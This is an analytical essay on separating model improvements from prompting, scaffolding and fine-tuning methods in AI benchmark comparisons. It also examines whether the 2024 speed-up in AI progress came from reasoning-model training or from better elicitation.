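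On GSM8K, the prompt "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score from 67.3% to 81.4%. Mathstral (83.8% to 86.1%) and Qwen (88.6% to 90.9%) each gained only 2.3 points. One of the published example problems explains the difference. Given only the question, Mathstral worked through it in numbered steps and got it right. Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right one partway through its explanation, and then rejected it.

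These models also have far fewer than the 100 billion weights that chain-of-thought prompting once seemed to need. Training gave these small models an ability that only large models had shown in 2022, and in two of the three it also made the prompt nearly unnecessary.

Medicine provides a more elaborate case. In 2023, Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt, a method for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4. For each question, it finds similar solved questions and puts them in the prompt with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. It then runs the question several times with the answer options in a different order and takes a majority vote. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared the results with those of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which got only a simple prompt:

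| Test | GPT-4o, simple prompt | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

On MedQA, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 11.6 points when both had simple prompts. But GPT-4o scored about 92% with Medprompt, which cuts the lead to roughly 4 points. Better prompting of the older model therefore closed about two-thirds of the apparent jump. Measured from the first release of GPT-4, which scored 78.9% with a simple prompt, the jump looks like 17 points.

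The remaining 4 points suggest that OpenAI's training did more than remove the need for a long prompt. The Japanese exam supports this, since it took place after o1-preview's training data ended and o1-preview scored higher on it than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. But the older model with Medprompt still scored higher on the clinical knowledge questions.

### Which methods lose their value?

Nori and colleagues also tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples significantly lowered its MedQA score and also lowered its average score on the other tests, but majority voting raised its score on every test. o1-preview's training had made the prompt for written reasoning redundant, but a single run still makes random errors that voting can remove.

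Small gains on a strong model may also reflect a limit of the test. Some MedQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so 96% may be close to the highest possible score. Such a ceiling could hide a benefit from better prompting, but it can't explain why solved examples made o1-preview worse.

A prompt that doesn't help now may never have helped. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests in which telling six models to act as experts did not consistently improve their answers to graduate-level questions. Researchers would have to run the same tests on older models to find out whether this advice is outdated or never worked.

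Elicitation still matters for recent models, but much of it is now done through scaffolds. Starace found that the effect of scaffolds does not necessarily shrink as models become more capable. Developers can build a method into their models only after someone has found it, so new methods for long tasks could create new gaps while the old ones close.

### Prompts that do harm

Some prompts help one kind of model but lower the scores of another. New models are often tested on a benchmark with worked examples from its training questions in the prompt. When Pushkin and colleagues did this with Mathstral on GSM8K, it scored at most 74.2%, almost 10 points less than with the question alone. They think the examples force Mathstral to imitate a style that doesn't suit it.

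Their case for Qwen is weaker. They put its best score with such examples at about 83%, against 88.6% without, but one of their own settings reached 87.6%. The score also depended on how they extracted the answer. With one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in a fixed format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer, so most of the apparent reasoning errors were formatting errors.

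Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, found that replacing ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with a prompt that asks for very brief steps helped one small open model and hurt another. On the same 120 mathematics questions, Phi-4 Mini Reasoning's correct answers rose from 83 to 98, while Qwen 2.5's fell from 88 to 56.

Phi is a reasoning model that writes very long replies, so it often runs out of tokens before it finishes. In a follow-up with a limit of 2,048 tokens, asking for concise reasoning raised its score from 28 to 40 out of 60. On 12 of the 14 questions it newly got right, its reply had hit the limit without the request but not with it. Qwen followed a similar request so literally that half of its replies were about four tokens or shorter, which left no room for reasoning.

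The benefit for Phi may be smaller than these scores suggest. On a separate set of 60 questions, the scoring program sometimes accepted a number from the middle of the model's reasoning as its answer. When a researcher checked whether the replies gave the right final answer, the gain shrank and was no longer statistically clear.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) claims that a prompt that did better than ordinary step-by-step prompting on an older OpenAI model did worse on a newer one, and calls this the "Prompting Inversion". The prompt told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine and forbade it to use common-sense knowledge that the problem didn't state. With GPT-4o, this prompt scored 97% and step-by-step prompting 93%. With GPT-5, the scores were 94.00% and 96.36%.

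The first half of this result rests on 100 problems, and the two prompts gave different results on only four of them. If the prompts were equally good, all four would still favour the same one an eighth of the time. The GPT-5 result is much harder to attribute to chance, with a difference of about 31 problems out of 1,317. But Khan lists the model as a preview version dated 1 October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced those answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that strict rules can hamper a strong model, though the idea is plausible.

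### Why a constant prompt is not a fair test

Giving every model the same plain question avoided the confound as long as no model used the new method unprompted. Once developers have trained the method into some models, those models use it on the plain question and the others don't, so the confound returns.

In the earlier toy chart, three yearly models score 20, 22 and 24 with the usual prompt, and a new method adds 30 points to each. If the developer trains the year-three model to use the method automatically, the scores with the usual prompt become 20, 22 and 54. These are the same figures as on the misleading chart of records, although nobody changed the prompt. When all three models use the new method, they still score 50, 52 and 54.

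The jump to 54 is real for people who type plain questions, who are most of a model's users, and it came from training. But that training mostly taught the new model to do by default what the two older models could already do when told to. An analyst who treated the 32-point gain as typical for a year of training would expect far too much improvement in year four.

Keeping an old prompting method causes the opposite error. Mistral AI reported that its Mathstral model scored 77.1% on GSM8K with worked examples, although the model could score 86.1% without them. A chart that kept the standard prompt of 2022 would make such models look weaker than they are.

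The choice of prompt can decide which of two models seems better. Pushkin and colleagues found that Llama beat Mathstral by 79.3% to 74.2% when the prompt included eight worked examples from the benchmark and an instruction about the format. With the question alone, Mathstral won by 83.8% to 67.3%. With the best prompt they tried for each model, Mathstral scored 86.1% and Llama 84.4%.

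## How can an analyst separate the model from the method?

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. On its web page for the model, Google put this score next to the previous record, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4, and noted in a footnote that the two models were tested with different prompting techniques.

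GPT-4 had answered each question after seeing five solved examples. Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them led to the same answer, the testers used that answer. Otherwise they used the answer the model gave without writing any steps. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models with both methods:

| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
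|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| 32 chains of thought | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points under the older method and led it by 2.7 under the newer one. The web page showed a lead of 3.6 points because it compared GPT-4's score under the older method with Gemini Ultra's score under the newer one.

The newer method also helped Google's model more than it helped GPT-4. In a separate breakdown, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers and only 85.0% when the testers took the most common answer from 32 reasoning chains. Its score reached 90.0% when they used the direct answer wherever the chains disagreed. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the most common answer, and using direct answers where the chains disagreed didn't raise its score further.

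Google's comparison for Gemini Pro, a smaller model, had the same flaw. The report lists Gemini Pro at 79.1% with eight chains of thought and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 70% with five examples. With five examples, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%, so most of its nine-point lead came from the method. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) compared the two companies' models using the same prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Gemini Pro by 2.5 points with five examples and by 8 with chain-of-thought prompting. In the same test, Mixtral, an open model, beat Gemini Pro by 3.6 points with five examples but lost to it by 2.5 with chain-of-thought prompting.

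### Why more data may not help

Google's MMLU scores are unusually informative because they cover both models with both methods. More often, a developer tests its new model with the latest method and copies older models' scores from earlier publications. The old and new models then each have a score with only one method, and the methods differ.

One can write a benchmark score as

S = a + bN + cM + dNM

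Here N is 1 for a new model and 0 for an old one, and M is 1 for a new method and 0 for an old one. A new model alone adds b points and a new method alone adds c. The interaction, d, is the gain beyond b + c from using both together.

If testers always pair old with old and new with new, N and M are always equal. The data then contain only two averages, a and a + b + c + d. Regression, the usual statistical tool for estimating several effects at once, can estimate the sum b + c + d but can't divide it between the model and the method. More tests of the same two pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't help divide it. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*.

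Real data usually contain a few exceptions, such as an old model that somebody tried in a new scaffold. With these, a regression can estimate the effects of the model and the method separately, but the estimates depend almost entirely on those few cases. The cases are also unlikely to be typical, because people tend to try a new method on an old model when they expect it to work, and to publish the result when it does.

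### Dividing a 50-point gain

Suppose we have all four scores for an old and a new model:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 70 |

A chart that shows only the old model with the old method and the new model with the new method shows a 50-point rise, from 20 to 70. If we change the model first, the score rises to 40 and then to 70, so the model contributes 20 points and the method 30. If we change the method first, the score rises to 30 and then to 70, so the model contributes 40 points and the method 10. Averaged over the two orders, the model contributes 30 points and the method 20.

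The results differ because the model and method interact. The new model alone adds 20 points and the new method alone adds 10, so 20 of the 50 points appear only when we use both. Those 20 points are credited to whichever we change second, and averaging the two orders splits them equally. Economists use the same averaging rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners. It is a fair convention, but no experiment could show that it gives the right division.

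On MMLU, switching from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra lowers the score by 2.7 points if we change the model first and raises it by 2.7 if we change the method first, so the model's average contribution is zero. By that measure, the whole 3.6-point rise over GPT-4 came from the method. But Gemini Ultra did worse than GPT-4 with one method and better with the other, and the average doesn't show this, so it is a poor substitute for the four scores.

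In practice, the old model's score with the new method is the one most likely to be missing. Suppose we don't know that it is 30. If we assume only that the new method doesn't hurt the old model and that the old model doesn't outscore the new one, the missing score could be anything from 20 to 70, so the new model's lead with the new method could be anything from 0 to 50 points.

The new model's score with the old method is much easier to get, because the developer has the model and the method is public. That one extra test shows how much the new model would have gained without the new method, which is 20 points in this example.

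### Five remedies

Analysts have several ways to deal with the problem, and each credits the new model in the example with a different gain:

| Remedy | Scores compared | Gain credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Use the old method for every model | 20 and 40 | 20 |
| Use the new method for every model, which means re-testing old ones | 30 and 70 | 40 |
| Use the best method known at each date | 20 and 70 | 50 |
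| Use a benchmark that needs no scaffold | Scores from a different test | Depends on the test |
| Report a range | All four | 20 to 40 |

An analyst can test every model with the same method. This takes few resources, is easy to check, and removes any difference that comes only from the testers' choice of method. It assumes that the method suits every model equally well, which was not true of chain-of-thought prompting. The software and settings also have to be the same. For example, *Gemini* lists two GPT-4 scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with apparently similar prompting: 50.3% from other researchers and 52.9% from Google's own test. Gemini Ultra scored 53.2%, so its lead was either 2.9 or 0.3 points.

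An analyst can use the best method known at each date, as AI Impacts does by recording the best known performance. As in the earlier toy chart, the result shows what people could get from AI at the time, not what training achieved. The analyst must also assume that people searched equally hard for good methods throughout. If a competition with a large prize leads hundreds of people to work on prompts for one benchmark, the chart will rise even if no new model comes out.

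**Re-testing old models with later methods** supplies the score that is usually missing. The analyst doesn't have to re-test every old model, because a claim about a particular jump depends mostly on the last few models before it and the first few after it. The comparison is fair only if testers spend similar effort adapting the method to each model, but a team that has just built a scaffold for its newest model has little reason to spend weeks tuning it for an old one.

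The bigger obstacle is that the company may have retired the old model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Google could still test GPT-4 in November 2023, eight months after OpenAI published the score of 86.4%. But OpenAI had released an updated GPT-4 in June, so the two scores in the GPT-4 column may come from different weights. Anyone with a copy can still run an old open model, though the strongest models were not open for most of this period.

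Some old models also can't use the new method. The original GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and the instructions and tool descriptions in many modern scaffolds are longer than that. A tester would have to shorten the scaffold, and would then be testing a different method. When a model has been retired, the analyst can test an available model of similar ability or estimate the gain from curves such as those of Ruan and colleagues. Both approaches assume the retired model would have responded like the others.

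An analyst can use a benchmark that needs no scaffold. If a test leaves little room for method, new methods can't raise its scores much. In the usual form of MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model has to choose one. In a *cloze* version, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as the next piece of text. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or match letters to answers.

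Cloze tests suit short factual answers, but they can't measure the ability to repair a large program. Many companies also don't let outsiders see their models' probabilities. A cloze test gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, so it could miss real progress from training in reasoning.

An analyst who has all four scores can say that the new model contributed between 20 and 40 of the 50 points. This is more honest than picking one order of changes, and it shows how much the estimate depends on that order. But the range covers only the two methods tested. With a third method, the gap between the models might be 10 points or 60.

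### Giving every model the same training

Giving every model the same prompt can't remove the effect of a method that developers have built into some of the models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to remove this effect by giving every model the same extra training before the test.

"Training on the test task" means any training that uses knowledge of how people will test the model. It differs from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating, just as practising multiple-choice questions differs from seeing the exam paper in advance. A little of this training can have a large effect. According to *Gemini*, about a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, brought Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%. Google instead reported 87.8%, from a version that had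 not trained on those pages, though the two tests also used different numbers of examples.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 open models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion weights, before any post-training. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to describe two relevant practices in their technical reports. Some had mixed examples of instructions and answers into the main training data, and others had chosen their data by checking which mixture gave the best benchmark scores.

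The researchers gave all the models the same prompts, with five solved examples, on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They then fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the score, C is the compute used in training, and r is the score from random guessing. The constant c is the amount of compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same training compute.

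The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers had learned to get much better results from the same amount of computing power.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested them on MMLU again. For GSM8K, they fine-tuned every model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than random guessing gained ten points or more. After fine-tuning, the newer models' lead was close to zero on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

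They also ran the experiment in reverse. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned one copy of each, which gave the copies a lead much like that of the newer models. The lead disappeared again when they fine-tuned both groups further. They also trained a program to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and GSM8K scores. It was right 74% of the time with the original older models, but only 52.5% of the time, little better than chance, with older models that had received some fine-tuning.

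The researchers measured apparent progress by drawing a curve of the best score at each level of training compute, first for the older models and then for all of them, and taking the area between the curves. Equal fine-tuning shrank that area to about a sixth of its original size. It also moved individual models in the GSM8K ranking by 7.7 places on average, and by as many as 21.

All of these comparisons hold training compute constant. They show that the newer models' extra efficiency on these two tests came mostly from practice at the kind of task in the test. The best models of 2024 may still have been better than those of 2022, because developers also spent more on computing power.

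### Does equal training hide real differences?

Equal fine-tuning could also hide real differences between models. A model needs far fewer than 600,000 mathematics problems to learn what kind of answer the tester wants, so the fine-tuning may have taught older models some mathematics that newer ones already knew.

The results rule out the extreme version of this objection, that fine-tuning made all the models equal. Models with more training compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and the relationship became clearer. Among the older models, a simple logarithmic curve explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

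The cloze version of MMLU is better evidence because it involves no extra training, so it can't have taught the older models anything. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant lead for newer models on it, or on HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, both of which people normally run in cloze form. When the researchers rewrote the HellaSwag and ARC questions in MMLU's style, with lettered options, newer models showed a lead about as large as the one on MMLU. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't know noticeably more than older models with the same training compute.

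The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. GSM8K has no such cloze check, and the mathematics problems used for fine-tuning include many rewritten from its training questions, which are separate from the test questions but very similar to them. The remaining lead is also less certain. In a related analysis, the researchers estimated it at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of about 6 points would be compatible with the data. The MMLU estimate was −0.4 points with a standard error of only 0.9.

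Fine-tuning could have hidden a lead for the newer models by lowering their scores. At the usual setting, it did lower the scores of several, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers trained those models more gently. They then repeated the MMLU experiment with the best of five settings for each newer model and the original settings for the older ones. This deliberately favoured the newer models, but their estimated lead rose only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

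The researchers also tested the models they had already fine-tuned on five more benchmarks. The newer models led on all five before fine-tuning, and the lead shrank on every one afterward. It was no longer significant on three, but remained significant on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on the most difficult problems in MATH.

This may mean that the newer models really were better at difficult problems, in which case the method can reveal real progress as well as remove false progress. It may also mean that the fine-tuning data, which the researchers had not adapted to these tests, gave the older models too little of the right practice. The researchers' argument depends on fine-tuning the models until further practice stops helping, and their main evidence for this is that the older models caught up. Where the older models didn't catch up, the results can't show whether they lacked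 ability or practice.

The remedy is also hard to apply to the models people argue about most. The tester needs access to the weights, and even these fairly small models took about 10,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. There is also no obvious set of 100,000 practice examples for a task such as running a research project.

### Estimating model and scaffold ability separately

When fine-tuning isn't possible, an analyst can separate the model from the method using existing scores, as long as some models have run in several scaffolds and some scaffolds have run several models. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) does this for coding agents using *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

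Ge and colleagues split the test-taker's ability into two parts. The probability that model m in scaffold s completes task j is

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's ability, and βⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two abilities add up to the difficulty, the probability is 50%.

They fitted this equation to public results from four coding benchmarks and estimated an ability of 2.0 for GPT-5, 0.5 for the scaffold OpenHands CodeAct 2.1, and −0.7 for the scaffold SWE-agent. On a task of difficulty 2, the equation gives GPT-5 a 64% chance of success in OpenHands and a 33% chance in SWE-agent. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scaffold abilities ranged from −3.0 to 1.5. The choice of model therefore made about twice as much difference as the choice of scaffold, though the models span several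 years of progress.

An analyst could plot θₘ against release dates to chart the progress of models with the contribution of scaffolds removed. The equation also predicts results for untested pairs of models and scaffolds. For example, it could estimate how a retired model would have done in a later scaffold, as long as each appears somewhere in the data.

Ge and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The benchmark's developers had run every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2, and other teams had submitted results from their own scaffolds, for a total of 38 models in 112 model-scaffold combinations. Ge and colleagues estimated each model's ability once from the Terminus 2 runs alone and once from all the runs with their equation. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974.

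That number is less impressive than it looks. Models had run in an average of about three scaffolds each, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that so few may explain the close match. Terminus 2 was one of the three, so roughly a third of the combinations of model and scaffold used for the second set of estimates were also used for the first. A high correlation is also easy to get when models differ as much as these do, even if the estimates contain errors between neighbouring models, which are the errors that matter for dating a jump.

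Predicting unseen combinations is a harder test. Ge and colleagues hid the results for pairs of models and scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and used the equation to predict them. Given one successful run and one failed run, the equation assigned the higher probability to the successful one 93% of the time. A simpler rule that used only each task's average success rate did so 85% of the time. The equation therefore captures something real about agents, at least when the model and the scaffold are both familiar.

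The scaffold estimates are much less reliable than the model estimates. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appeared only once, so there is no way to tell whether a good result came from the scaffold or from an unusually good match with its one model. Ge and colleagues noticed that scaffolds that appeared once with a strong model tended to get high scores.

The equation also has no interaction term, so it assumes that a better scaffold is better for every model. Ge and colleagues tried a version that let some models depend more on their scaffold than others, and it predicted results no better. But a formula that used only the higher of the two abilities predicted results almost as well (0.937 against 0.939 on the same measure). The measure apparently doesn't distinguish between very different formulas, so these scores are weak evidence that abilities simply add up.

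Li and colleagues' 2026 tests contradict the assumption that the abilities of a model and its scaffold add up. Claude Opus 5 completed more tasks in OpenHands than in PI, while GPT-6 Astra did better in PI. If the abilities added up, both models would do better in the same scaffold. Ge and colleagues themselves warn that abilities may stop adding up as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

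The 20-40-30-70 example shows how much this could matter. Suppose all the tasks are equally difficult and the old model has been retired, so the analyst can't measure its score of 30 with the new method. The new method raises the new model's odds of success from 40 to 60 to 70 to 30, a factor of 3.5. The equation assumes that the method helps the old model just as much, so it multiplies the old model's odds of 20 to 80 by 3.5, which gives a predicted score of 47 instead of 30. The analyst would then estimate the new model's lead with the new method at 23 points, when the true lead is 40.

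### What a claim of a trend break should report

Someone who claims that AI progress sped up at a certain date should report four things:

- the exact version of each model near the break, with its release date;
- the method used for each score, with the date of the test and the date when the method became available;
- the score of the first model after the break with the old method, and of the last model before it with the new method;
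- the range of gains that these scores allow for the model alone.

If the older model is no longer available, the claim should be that models and methods together improved faster, unless other evidence separates them.

Most published evaluations omit even the basic facts needed to separate the model from the method, such as the test date and, for reasoning models, whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor based these findings on the 4,766 papers they could examine in full text. They used an AI model to read the papers, so the exact counts may be somewhat off, but small errors wouldn't change the overall result.

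Stricter journals do better on some points. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 96.9% named the model version. Only about half gave the date of the test or the exact prompt, and 15.1% described how they handled randomness in the model's output. A reader of these papers would therefore usually know which model produced a score, but often not the method used to get it.

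Abstracts give even less detail. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and only 2.2% of those on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on. They propose a 13-item checklist that includes the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. If researchers filled it in, an analyst could see which combinations of model and method they had tested and run the missing ones before the older models are retired.

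## Did the speed-up of 2024 come from better models or better elicitation?

AI progress sped up on several measures during 2024, around when developers began to release reasoning models. Most of the speed-up probably came from training, and little of it from better prompts or scaffolds for existing models. But the training may have worked largely by getting models to use abilities they already had, and researchers still disagree about how much new ability it added.

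### How large was the speed-up?

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to compare models released years apart. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) set at 150.

In its first analysis of the trend, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and tracked the highest score at each date, which gave 17 data points. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a single date, testing 5,000 possible dates. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

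The size of the speed-up is very uncertain because there are only seventeen data points. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of the estimates. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024.

A line with a bend will also beat a straight line if progress follows a smooth, accelerating curve, and this analysis didn't test such curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidates:

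- a single straight line;
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models;
- a line that could have one bend;
- five curves that steepen gradually, from one that barely accelerates to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if it is useless for prediction. So Epoch AI used a form of cross-validation that imitates forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early models only, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

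Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Some of the smooth curves also predicted well, so the exact shape of the speed-up is still uncertain.

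A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for these tasks, with no outside tools, and developers have probably not trained models for such conditions. But WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so its data could easily fail to show a change of pace. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

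The newest data, from September 2026, show the same pattern. Epoch AI found that the record for reasoning models had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for other models. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

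Roughly three quarters of the reasoning models' 18-point lead over the older trend in June 2026 came from their steeper slope, and a quarter from the initial jump. Their line had reached 162 by then, while the older line, if extended, would have reached about 144.

### Does the date point to reasoning models?

April 2024 was five months before the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's 90% range for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date is before that release. Another analyst dropped a random fifth of the record-setting models from METR's data, refitted a bent line, and repeated this a few thousand times. The median date was late April 2024. Only 5% of the estimates fell after mid-May 2024, but another 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

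These dates seem to rule out reasoning models as the cause. However, a line with a bend can't jump. If progress jumps in September and then continues at a steeper rate, the best bend will come earlier, so that the steep part of the line has time to reach the later points. One can estimate the size of this effect from Epoch AI's separate lines, by dividing the jump by the difference in slope:

4.7 ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

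The two lines therefore cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. We would expect a fitted bend around April even if nothing had changed until September.

The scores of individual models are better evidence that something changed earlier. These are some of the ECI records set by models that Epoch AI does not class as reasoning models:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
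| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. The average of 6 points a year hides this change. The later pace, about 11 points a year, is not far below that of reasoning models. The flat stretch is uncertain, though, because GPT-4's score has a 90% range of 121 to 130.

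METR's data show something similar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, about twice the best result for any version of GPT-4 released before it. o1-preview reached 22 minutes that September, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October. The uncertainty ranges are wide here too (12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview), but ordinary models were clearly doing about as well as the reasoning model.

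So reasoning models probably don't explain the whole speed-up. The training behind them might explain more of it, since developers could have used similar training on models that gave short answers. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer, and long written reasoning all came within a few months of each other. It also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap for less than six months. The identification problem arises again because model type and release date change almost together.

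DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has two models that allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. V3 is an ordinary model, and R1, released less than a month later, is a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1's extra training took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the original training run. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. Reasoning training, combined with the longer answers it leads to, can therefore produce a jump at least as large as the one in September 2024.

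### Did training only bring out what was there?

There is a good case that the 2024 speed-up came from better elicitation. People had known since 2020 that models do better when they write out their steps, and reasoning models do this without being prompted to. Nori and colleagues closed about two-thirds of the gap between an older model and o1-preview on a medical exam by giving the older model a better prompt.

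The training method also suggests that the speed-up came from elicitation. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model has no success to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that methods of this kind can't make progress on a problem if the model never produces a correct answer.

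Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A made-up example shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
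|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model nine times better on a single attempt, yet it can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems that the model solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

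With that many attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass many tests.

Later work supports this view for small models and short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training was in formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that such training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

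But these experiments don't show that the speed-up of 2024 was an elicitation overhang. The main base models Yue and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, came out in July and September 2024, after the estimated bend in April. Even if those models already had the abilities, models from 2023 may not have.

The number of attempts also matters. A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among what may be hundreds of wrong ones. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, but a student with a mathematics problem usually can't. When only one attempt was allowed, the trained models were better.

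Developers also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that this did expand the range of problems the small model could solve. The distilled model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

### What prompting alone never produced

Reasoning models can work on a problem for tens of thousands of tokens, using the failure of one approach to choose the next. No known prompt gets an older model to do this reliably. "Let's think step by step" produced a few lines of working. Adding the word "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop makes the text longer, but the answers don't keep improving as it grows. Running many short attempts in parallel is less efficient than running one long attempt, because the model can't use mistakes from one attempt to improve another.

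The base models could already produce such reasoning, but too rarely for it to be useful. Yue and colleagues picked out correct solutions from 2,048 attempts at the hardest questions of a mathematics competition, and many were long and included the model checking its own work. Training made such reasoning common. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined.

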